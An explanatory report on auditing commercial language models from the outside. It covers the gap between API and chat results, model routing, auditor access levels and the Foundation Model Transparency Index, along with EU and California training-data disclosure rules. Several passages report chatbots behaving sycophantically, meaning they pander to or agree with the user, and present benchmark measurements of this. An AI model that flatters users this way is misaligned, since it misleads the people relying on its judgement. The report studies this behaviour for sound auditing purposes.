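# Black-box auditing of frontier AI models as their developers disclose less

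## What an auditor can see of an AI model

Black-box auditing means checking an AI system from the outside, by sending it inputs and studying its outputs. The auditor sees roughly what a paying customer sees. Researchers use this method on commercial language models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose developers now publish less about how they build them.

The word "audit" has a wider and a narrower sense. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use it for any structured evaluation of how well a model, or the method behind it, meets stated requirements. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reserve "frontier AI auditing" for third-party work with deep access to non-public information. They call the broader activity assessment, and divide it into verification (confirming a specific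 claim, such as a figure for computing power) and evaluation (measuring or describing a system's properties). By their definitions, a study based only on queries is an assessment but not a frontier audit. Researchers who run such studies usually call them audits anyway. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), for example, call their study an audit in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, and place it in an older tradition of testing online platforms from the user's side.

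### From text to probabilities

Before a language model processes text, a component called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. The tokenizer has a fixed list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary. For any stretch of text, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, measuring how well that token would continue the text. A formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of them all. The system picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one.

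*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example with a vocabulary of three tokens. The text so far is "The dog chased".

| Next token | Logit | e to that power | Probability | Log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.659 | −0.42 |
| ball | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.242 | −1.42 |
| car | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.099 | −2.32 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of the probability, which is the form providers usually report, if they report probabilities at all. "Cat" and "ball" differ by 1.0 in log-probability, as they do in logits. Anyone who sees the log-probabilities therefore knows the logits, up to a constant shared by all tokens.

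A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax step. At temperature 0.5 the probability of "cat" rises to 0.86, and at temperature 2 it falls to 0.50. (The paper prints 0.90 and 0.46, apparently through arithmetic errors.) Some systems always choose the most probable token. When a system samples instead, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, any token with a positive probability can be chosen, so the same prompt may produce "cat" on one try and "ball" on the next.

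Each answer is one draw from a distribution, so an auditor who sees only text has to estimate the distribution by repeating the query. Estimating the 0.659 for "cat" to within three percentage points takes about a thousand repetitions, while an auditor who can see the log-probability needs only one query. The difference is larger still for rare outputs, because an answer with a probability of one in ten thousand appears, on average, once in ten thousand tries.

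### What the developer knows and the customer does not

The model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns a sequence of tokens into a set of logits. Large models have billions of them. The computation runs through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the model's depth. Within the stack, the model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers whose fixed length is the hidden dimension.

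*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the last step of a model's computation as z = Wh. Here h is the final layer's output, a vector of length d (the hidden dimension), W is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary and d columns, and z is the vector of logits. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, for example, would have about 410 million parameters in W alone. Most commercial providers do not disclose a model's depth, hidden dimension or parameter count, which together determine what it costs to run and how much memory it needs, and also affect what it can do.

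Developers also withhold information about training, the process that sets the parameters' values. Training usually has two stages, which *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) describes. In pretraining, the developer fits the model to a very large body of text from sources such as books, articles, Wikipedia and the web archive Common Crawl. Fine-tuning then improves the model on particular tasks and brings its outputs closer to what people expect. "Post-training" is the common name for everything the developer does to the model after pretraining.

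An outsider may want to know about each stage for different reasons. The pretraining data bear on copyright, and on whether a high test score reflects ability or contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the data. In post-training, Casper and colleagues note, the model may have absorbed the biases of the people whose judgements shaped it if they came from an unrepresentative group. The tokenizer can also be private, although customers pay by the token and so see a token count.

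Some developers let anyone download a model's weights. The architecture and parameter count of an open-weight model like this are public, even if the developer doesn't disclose the training data.

### The model and the product around it

Very few customers query a bare model. The rest use either a chat product, such as the ChatGPT website, or an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model on the provider's machines. In both cases, other components may act on the request or the reply. A chat product typically adds a system prompt, a block of instructions that the user does not see, before the user's own words, and it may run a web search. Safety filters can block a request before it reaches the model or block the answer before it reaches the customer, and a router may send the request to a different model.

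Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this surrounding machinery. Between March and May 2026 they sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to seven chat systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families and to the closest matching API models, five times each. The API answers scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, but some gaps were far wider. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% on a test of common-sense sentence completion through the API and 75% in the chat product. Another test presents a personal dispute from both sides and counts how often a system avoids agreeing with whoever is writing. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided this in 73% of cases through the API and 44% in chat. The chat product sometimes scored higher, as GPT 5.3 Instant did on a test of social bias.

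Wang and colleagues tested whether system prompts explain the accuracy gap between the API and the chat product by placing publicly circulating copies of the providers' prompts before their API queries. Repeated answers became less consistent, much as they were in chat, but the average absolute gap in accuracy barely moved, from 6.5 points to 6.4 for the five models with a circulating prompt. Changing the temperature made no significant difference to accuracy. The researchers list nine layers where the gap could arise, from input handling to output formatting, and could not observe two of them at all: the system that schedules and serves requests, and the exact version of the weights. Some of the gap may therefore come from a different model behind the same name, which they acknowledge as a central limitation. Whatever the cause, the API score is a poor guide for users of the chat product.

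An auditor also cannot predict the direction of the difference between a chat product and the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times more often in the chat product than through the API. With ChatGPT-5 the differences were much smaller, but the chat product showed more of the harmful behaviours the study tracked than the API did.

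Routing can leave an auditor unsure which model answered a request. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) surveys what providers document about routing. Google offers "latest" model names that switch to each new version when it is released. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, can switch to another model if the chosen one is down or refuses to answer. Several platforms report parts of the route, such as the model that answered or the class of service, but Schmalbach found none that supplies a complete record for each answer.

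Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* gives a current example. Automated classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In the Claude apps, Opus 5 normally answers in Fable's place if the classifiers flag a request about biology, and Opus 4.8 does so for offensive cybersecurity. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the substitute until the user switches back. The classifiers also examine files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger the change. Through the API, a blocked request ends with a stop reason unless the customer has set up a substitute. An auditor who put a list of virology questions to "Fable 5" in the app could therefore end up measuring Opus 5 instead. The notice makes this switch easy to catch, but an auditor would have much less evidence if a provider switched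 models silently.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit should have at least black-box access, because such access yields concrete evidence about the actual system, and that the results are bound to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. This is true of the interface the auditor queried, as it was configured that day. The experiments with chat products and APIs show that results from one interface can be a poor guide to behaviour on another.

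### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues sort auditors' access into four kinds. They took the first three rows of the table from software testing and computer security, and added the fourth.

| Access | What the auditor has | A question it can answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, nothing else | Does the product give different answers to users who call themselves conservative and users who call themselves liberal? |
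| Grey-box | Some internal quantities as well, such as token probabilities | How probable is a given harmful answer, even if it never appears in a sample? |
| White-box | The weights and internal activity, with the means to run and modify the model | Do the model's internal representations distinguish conservative from liberal users at all? |
| Outside-the-box | Information about how the developer built and deployed the model: data, code, documents, internal test results | Did the developer train on a particular copyrighted book? |

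The two questions about politics come from Casper and colleagues' example of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to pander to its user. With black-box access, the auditor can try many prompts and look for pandering. Finding any proves that the model panders, but finding none shows only that those prompts did not elicit it, and the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited. With white-box access, the auditor can record the model's activations, the numbers passing through its layers, and train a small classifier to tell from them which politics the user has professed. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way, because the activations do not seem to contain the information it would need. Casper and colleagues conclude from differences like this that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

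An auditor with black-box access also can't tell which component produced a response. A refusal might come from post-training, the system prompt or a filter that stopped the request before it reached the model, and the auditor sees the same refusal in each case.

The borders between the categories are not fully settled. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts information about the model and access to the model on separate scales, so an auditor can have a lot of one and little of the other. It counts fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. Both papers class token probabilities as grey-box. By that standard, many ordinary API customers have a little grey-box access, since Ellis and colleagues report that most commercial providers still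 return the log-probability of each token the model produces, though no longer those of the alternatives. Ellis and colleagues nevertheless put "black-box" in the title of a paper whose method depends on these log-probabilities. Because the labels vary, it is worth checking what the auditor actually received in any audit.

### How often a test is wrong

Most black-box tests produce a score, and the auditor has to decide how high a score counts as a positive finding. Suppose a test scores texts by how likely they are to have been in a model's training data, and an auditor tries it on nine texts for which the answer is public. The four that were in the data score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the five that were not score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

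If the auditor flags everything above 0.55, the test flags three of the four texts that were in the data. It also flags one of the five that were not, which scored 0.7. The false positive rate, the share of texts not in the data that the test wrongly flags, is therefore one in five, or 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers that rate to zero, but the test then flags only two of the four texts that were in the data.

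The AUC (area under the curve) is a single figure that does not depend on which cutoff the auditor chooses. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The nine texts make 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one positive and one negative. The text from the training data has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUC is 17/20, or 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

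A test with a good AUC can still produce many false accusations. Suppose a test catches half of the texts a developer used, has a false positive rate of just 1%, and is run on 10,000 books, of which the developer used 100. It will flag 50 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so about two in three flags will be wrong. For an auditor who means to accuse a company, the false positive rate and roughly how common the offence is matter more than the AUC. In safety testing, the more serious mistake is often a false negative, where the evaluator fails to find a dangerous capability that exists.

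All of these figures require cases where the right answer is already known, and outsiders do not know it for a closed model. Auditors therefore usually calibrate a method on models whose true properties are public before applying it to closed ones. Ellis and colleagues, for instance, tested their method for estimating the hidden dimension on 32 open models and found an average error of 23% against the published values. Whether the error would be similar for a commercial model depends on how closely that model resembles those 32, and outsiders lack the information to check this when the developer keeps the architecture private.

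## How much developers disclose: the Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies from 0 to 100 on how much they publish about their main models. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. Examples include the language models described above and image generators such as Midjourney's. Researchers at Stanford and several other American universities have published three editions. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025, so companies seem to have lost most of what they gained in 2024.

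The December 2025 edition was still the latest on the project's website in July 2026. It covers models that were flagships in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. All three companies have since released newer models.

### How the researchers score a company

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. (A journal published the same edition in 2026, as Wan and colleagues.) The indicators fall into three domains, ranging from the resources used to build a model to its users.

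| Domain | Indicators | Example | Average points in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upstream: what went into the model | 34 | How much computing did the final training run use? | 9.2 |
| Model: its properties, tests and release | 30 | Does the developer describe the architecture in detail? | 13.8 |
| Downstream: how people use it, and under what rules | 36 | Is the default system prompt public? | 17.8 |

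To earn the point for the training data size indicator, a company has to say how much data it used, in a suitable unit such as tokens, with separate figures for text, images and audio. One significant figure is precise enough. Unused data and test data don't count. The *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) includes a sample answer of 3 trillion tokens of text, a million images and 500,000 hours of audio. IBM answered that it had trained its 8-billion-parameter Granite model on 12 trillion tokens, and got the point.

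Each edition of the index has gathered its information differently. In 2023 the researchers searched public documents themselves. In 2024 they asked 19 companies to submit reports, and 14 did. In 2025 only seven of 23 agreed. The researchers then wrote reports for six more companies that they considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The other ten got no score. They included Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had declined to submit reports. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

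For the six reports they wrote, the researchers searched by hand and also ran an AI agent over the companies' websites and documents. The agent found information that people had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, though it missed information that people found on eight. The 2023 edition used only human searchers, so it probably missed some disclosures too.

Two researchers scored every indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and had a week to send a first response, which often led to meetings and long email exchanges. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. The score of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose by 19 points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much work its staff put into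 the exercise, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

### What companies disclosed in 2025

IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition. The AI company Writer scored 72 and AI21 scored 66. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, scored between 26 and 46. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The top three all sell mainly to businesses, whose own risks depend on the model they buy. That can't fully explain their high scores, because Amazon has the same kind of customers and scored only 39.

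Companies disclosed least about their training data. On the five indicators for the data's properties (size, languages, subject matter, outside access and whether others could replicate it), they earned 15% of the available points on average, and eight of the 13 earned none. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing and 29% for the model's reach and effects after release. They earned 69% for acceptable use policies, and every company publishes a list of what customers may not do.

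Mistral and Midjourney earned none of the 34 upstream points, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing their final training run used. They were also the only two to disclose what their model cost to build, which was about $10 million for IBM's and $7–8 million for Writer's. Wan and colleagues note that developers were most secretive about the models that, by outside estimates, used the most computing.

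Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned none of the four points for information about the model itself. A company must disclose the model's size, components, architecture, and input and output types to earn one of these points, so a company that withholds only the parameter count does not earn it.

Test results are easier to find, since good ones help sell the product. All the companies except Midjourney published evaluations of what their models can do, but only AI21 and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. Four companies (AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

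No company, including IBM with its 95 points, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which readers need to know to judge contamination. Outsiders cannot measure this overlap directly because they don't have the training data, as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap*. Zhang and colleagues surveyed developers' practices and found five models with published overlap figures and an explanation of the method. They obtained new information about three more by asking the developers.

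### How much of the fall is real

The 2024 and 2025 averages cover different groups of companies. The table gives scores for the nine companies that appear in both. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that AI21's score fell by less than 10 points, so the table shows that fall as a range.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
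| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | IBM |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Writer |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Amazon |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | The researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Google |
| AI21 Labs | 67 to 75 | 66 | −1 to −9 | AI21 Labs |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | OpenAI |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Meta |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | The researchers |

The average for these nine companies fell by 5 or 6 points, from about 55 to 49, while the overall average fell by 17. The other 11 or 12 points came from changes in which companies were scored. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney joined the index with an average of 21.5, and the five companies that dropped out after 2024 had averaged more than 60.

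Even the smaller figure mixes two kinds of report. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but the researchers had to write Anthropic's and Mistral's in 2025. Among the seven companies that wrote their own both times, the average score fell by less than 2 points, much less than the 9.71 points that companies gained, on average, by responding to their draft scores. Large gains by IBM and Writer nearly offset the declines at the other five, which averaged 10 to 12 points.

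In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. It is hard to say how much of this gap comes from who wrote the report. A company can reveal things that no outsider could have found, but companies that refuse to write a report may also be more secretive in general. To separate these effects, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something public by nature, such as a change log or downloadable weights. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these six points and the others 3.5, so some of the overall gap is a real difference in openness, though some probably comes from who wrote the report.

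The indicators changed as well. Only nine of the 100 are the same as in 2024, 55 are new, and the researchers derived the other 36 by rewording, splitting or merging old ones. Several became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by saying that its language model was capable of "text generation", but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier to satisfy. Companies now need to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, and they can earn some points by naming the supplier that holds a figure they lack. Wan and colleagues do not report rescoring the 2024 reports against the new indicators, which would show the net effect of these changes.

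The six companies that appear in all three editions still scored higher on average in 2025 than in 2023. Their average rose from 36 in 2023 to about 53 in 2024, then fell to 43 in 2025. The 2024 peak came partly from the request for reports, which led companies to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Meta and OpenAI, the two highest scorers of the six in 2023, had become the two lowest by 2025, with Meta falling from 54 to 31 and OpenAI from 48 to 35. Over the same period, AI21 rose from 25 to 66 and Amazon from 12 to 39.

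The best evidence of a real decline is in the individual answers, which show companies withholding facts about a new flagship model that they had published about the previous one. In 2024 AI21 reported that training had taken 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and 1.2 trillion tokens of data. In 2025 it disclosed none of these figures and wrote instead that its computing suppliers had sustainability programmes. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. In GPT-4's documentation it fully described how it enforces its usage rules, but in o3's it mentioned only that the model can refuse to generate an image.

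Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. It no longer described the stages of training or the instructions it gave to the people who produced data, and it disclosed the type of chip it had used but not the number. Mistral's 37-point fall, which included 15 points in the upstream domain, is harder to interpret. Its flagship in the 2024 edition was Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, and in 2025 it was Medium 3, which customers can use only through an API. Some of the fall reflects this change of product, and some may have occurred because the researchers wrote the second report.

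The 17-point fall is therefore a poor measure of how much companies changed their behaviour. The evidence supports the narrower claim that several of the largest developers stopped publishing particular facts, while two smaller AI developers, IBM and Writer, published many more.

### What a point is worth

Critics objected to the scoring as soon as the first edition appeared. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), Lambert and three co-authors argued that the index mostly measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Their clearest example was GPT-4, which earned half of the points for methods and basic model facts. They thought it should have earned none because, in their view, OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it made the model. They also warned that a company could raise its score just by hiring people to write documents,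 and that outsiders cannot verify most of what a company writes about a closed model.

The critics had a stake in the matter because they or their institutions had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open research model that the index had scored. They calculated that it deserved 87% and said the index's researchers had overlooked information in papers that the model's documentation linked to.

The 2025 indicators address the GPT-4 complaint, since OpenAI now gets no points for information about the model, but the other problems remain. Every indicator has equal weight, so publishing the terms of use, which every company does, earns as much as publishing the size of the training data. A company can also earn a point by explaining why it will not answer. For example, IBM got the point for the indicator on what developers pay for licensed data partly by stating that its contract with one supplier, Webhose,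 forbids disclosure.

IBM's figure for computing, 5.66 × 10²³ operations, is for Granite 3.0, although the index lists Granite 3.3 as the company's flagship. For the 2025 edition, the researchers gave companies a sample answer for each indicator for the first time. They observe that nearly all of IBM's answers copy the format of the samples. This makes the answers easier to compare, but it also fits the critics' prediction that companies would learn to tailor their answers to the index.

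### Open weights and open development

The five companies with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 in 2025, compared with 35 for the eight with closed ones. IBM and AI21 account for all of that lead. The other three, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, averaged 30, though their open models are far better known. Writer, a company with a closed flagship model, outscored every open developer except IBM.

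Releasing a model's weights directly satisfies one of the index's 100 indicators and helps with a few others, because it also makes the architecture and parameter count public. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba each earned three of the four points for information about the model, while OpenAI and Google earned none. But the weights do not reveal the training data, and the three companies each earned one of the five points for its properties, for stating its size. The weights also do not show how much electricity the developer used or what risks it tested for.

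Open weights can make some information harder to collect. A developer that serves its model through an API can count requests and sort them by purpose, but it can't see what people do with a copy on their own machines. Lambert and his co-authors complained that BLOOM-Z lost points for this reason. Its host couldn't know how many people the model affected, and monitoring them would have broken their trust.

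In open development, the developer publishes not only the model's weights but also the training code and either the data or enough detail for others to reassemble it. The critics cite BLOOM, the model on which BLOOM-Z is based, as a project whose developers set out to work this way. The 2025 edition covers only companies, so it leaves out the universities and non-profit groups that have less to lose from open development. Of the 13 companies, only IBM released code that others could use to train and run its model.

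Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), in which four of the researchers announced the results, credits only IBM with giving enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data. The scoring notes require less than this suggests. A company must list its public datasets and those available from third parties, and say where to get them, but it doesn't have to supply anything for datasets it made itself. IBM's list includes some datasets of its own that are not public. Schellman, which audited IBM for a certificate in AI management, is the only outside body IBM names as having direct access to the training data.

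## Why developers disclose less, and how auditors came to rely on queries

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described the model's capabilities at length but disclosed little about how it was built. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and outlines its training in two sentences: pretraining on public and licensed data, then fine-tuning with human feedback. It gives no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons.

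Three years earlier, OpenAI had disclosed much more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, has a table with the design of eight models. The largest had 175 billion parameters, 96 layers and a hidden dimension of 12,288. OpenAI also reported each model's learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the parameters) and that it had trained all eight on 300 billion tokens. The paper breaks the training data down by source, but identifies two large collections of books only as "Books1" and "Books2".

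In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI sometimes gave a ratio where it had once given a figure. It had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from smaller models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. The report's charts of these predictions set GPT-4's computing power to 1, and the report never gives the actual amount. OpenAI did reveal some facts that outsiders could hardly have found themselves. It had accidentally mixed parts of the benchmark BIG-bench into the training data, and it had deliberately included some practice problems from GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

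OpenAI also said it was committed to independent auditing. It planned to share further technical details with additional third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

### Five explanations for secrecy

Developers most readily cite competition as their reason for disclosing less. OpenAI put it first in the GPT-4 report. That same week Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was a more important reason than safety for the time being, and that OpenAI kept its training data private for much the same reason as the number of parameters. Among outside critics, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, blame the loss of openness about data on the "AI race" and a wish to avoid liability. Developers also object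 to disclosure laws on competitive grounds. According to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, they fear that rivals could use a detailed summary to work out a training strategy and repeat it with similar data.

Still, competition doesn't explain everything that companies withhold. In 2025, OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, although the partnership was common knowledge in the industry.

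OpenAI's second reason, safety, is harder to assess because the GPT-4 report doesn't explain it. Presumably, publishing how the model was trained would help others build an equally capable one with fewer safeguards. This is a reasonable argument for withholding training methods, but a weaker one for withholding the number of parameters, which by itself doesn't help anyone misuse a model. The safety reason is also hard to separate from competition, because withholding the methods also keeps them from rivals who would use them carefully.

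Companies also want to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users and listed competitive advantage among its reasons. Fear of distillation can explain restrictions on what an API returns, such as hidden reasoning or missing log-probabilities, but not why developers withhold facts about data, computing and energy. Someone distilling a model needs its answers and has little use for a list of the websites its developer crawled.

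The threat of copyright claims is a strong explanation for why developers disclose less about their training data in particular. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright suits have given developers an incentive to be opaque about their datasets, citing an account of *Bartz v. Anthropic* as his example. A group of authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books, and in June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. Its legal exposure came from where it had got its copies, which a detailed list of data sources would reveal.

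The case is less of a warning to a company that bought its books, since the judge accepted the training itself. Orr also infers the incentive from the lawsuits and doesn't cite any company's account of its own decision. No developer is likely to announce that it is hiding evidence from plaintiffs, so the lack of such statements is weak evidence either way. A clearer limit is that copyright gives no reason to conceal a model's depth or parameter count, which OpenAI stopped publishing at the same time as its data sources.

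Finally, openness may not be profitable. If customers cared much about documentation, the companies that disclose most would probably do well commercially, but the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all scored below 50 on the 2025 index. This could explain why a company doesn't collect and publish new information. It explains less well why a company would stop reporting a kind of figure it reported a year earlier, because it already has a routine for producing the number.

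Laws that compel disclosure are a rough test of these explanations. If companies stay silent mainly because nobody rewards them for publishing, the threat of a fine should make them publish fully and on time. A company that is keeping secrets from rivals, or evidence from plaintiffs, would be more likely to publish late, write in general terms, and leave out the facts those readers want.

### The European summary of training data

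Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models (roughly what the transparency index calls foundation models) to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027.

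Providers must use a six-page template, which the AI Office published nine days before the duty began. In the first section, the provider identifies itself and the model and gives the types and amounts of training data. The second section covers data sources, with separate parts for public datasets, private datasets, web pages the provider crawled, users' data, synthetic data (AI-generated text or images) and other sources. In the third, the provider describes how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

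The template allows quite general answers. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a website that compiles the completed forms, notes that providers give the amount of each type of data only as a broad range and mark whole categories of source yes or no. The law firm Slaughter and May describes the template as a minimal baseline that requires less detail about licensed data. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025) explains that open-source models are not exempt, and that a provider that keeps training a model after release must update its summary at least every six months. According to WilmerHale, the Commission doesn't plan to check summaries against the training data, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from a scientific panel.

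Blankvoort and her or his co-authors' review was the first study of how providers were using the template.

 

They searched for every published summary and had found five by 12 January 2026. They scored each on 242 measures of transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether a reader can find the document, understand it and act on it). Four passed. The summary for Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, earned straight As, Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM passed comfortably, and Microsoft's for Phi failed. Outsiders can only partly judge correctness, because they can't compare a summary with the data it describes.

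Blankvoort and colleagues reported that in March 2026, seven months after the duty began, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no summary of their training data. Some developers had written a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, which doesn't meet the requirement. The researchers argued that if small teams of open-source developers could write a good summary, well-funded companies could too. They suspected that the companies were taking advantage of the year in which nobody could fine them.

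That year ended on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the AI Office's new powers to demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Five days later the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, published a new count, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), which covers summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, among others.

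The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Some of the questions concerned safety. Others went to companies that had published no summary and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The Commission would not name the recipients (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026).

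By December the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries, and its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, included grades for 64 of them. The table shows a selection.

| Provider | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
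| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

Ten summaries earned at least a B+ for both qualities. They came from six organisations, none of which makes one of the best-known chat products. All six of OpenAI's graded summaries and all eight of Anthropic's got a D+ for usefulness. The Lab based these grades on its own reading of the Act, and its researchers have argued publicly for fuller disclosure. The AI Office may be more lenient.

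The Lab also listed 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, needed a summary but didn't seem to have one. They include four of IBM's Granite models and two of Writer's Palmyra models, although IBM and Writer scored highest on the 2025 transparency index. The Lab may have missed some documents, since it says summaries are very hard to find. OpenAI's, for example, was on a general help page about the AI Act, not with its model documentation. A company can also disclose a lot voluntarily and still not complete a particular government's form.

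Enforcement clearly made a difference. The largest American developers went from no summaries in March to several by early August, so they had the information and could publish it once withholding it became risky. This fits the idea that openness had previously brought them no reward, though the content of the summaries fits it less well. In August most providers named Common Crawl, the public web archive, as a source but didn't say which version they had used. No provider named the websites it had crawled, though the template has a field for them. The AI Accountability Lab also found no mention of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training.

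When a developer doesn't say which version of Common Crawl it used, the omission suggests fear of legal claims, though it could be carelessness. Publishers would gain the most from knowing the version, because they could look up whether their pages were in it. Competition doesn't explain the omission well, since rivals can download every version, and paperwork can't explain it, since naming a version takes only a few words. A list of crawled websites would interest both publishers and competitors, so a developer might withhold it for legal or competitive reasons. Neither the version nor the list would help anyone distil or misuse a model.

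### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's own disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that developers have offered to the public since January 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering 12 categories, including who owns the datasets or where they came from, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they include personal information or copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law doesn't define how detailed the summary must be, as Mondaq points out.

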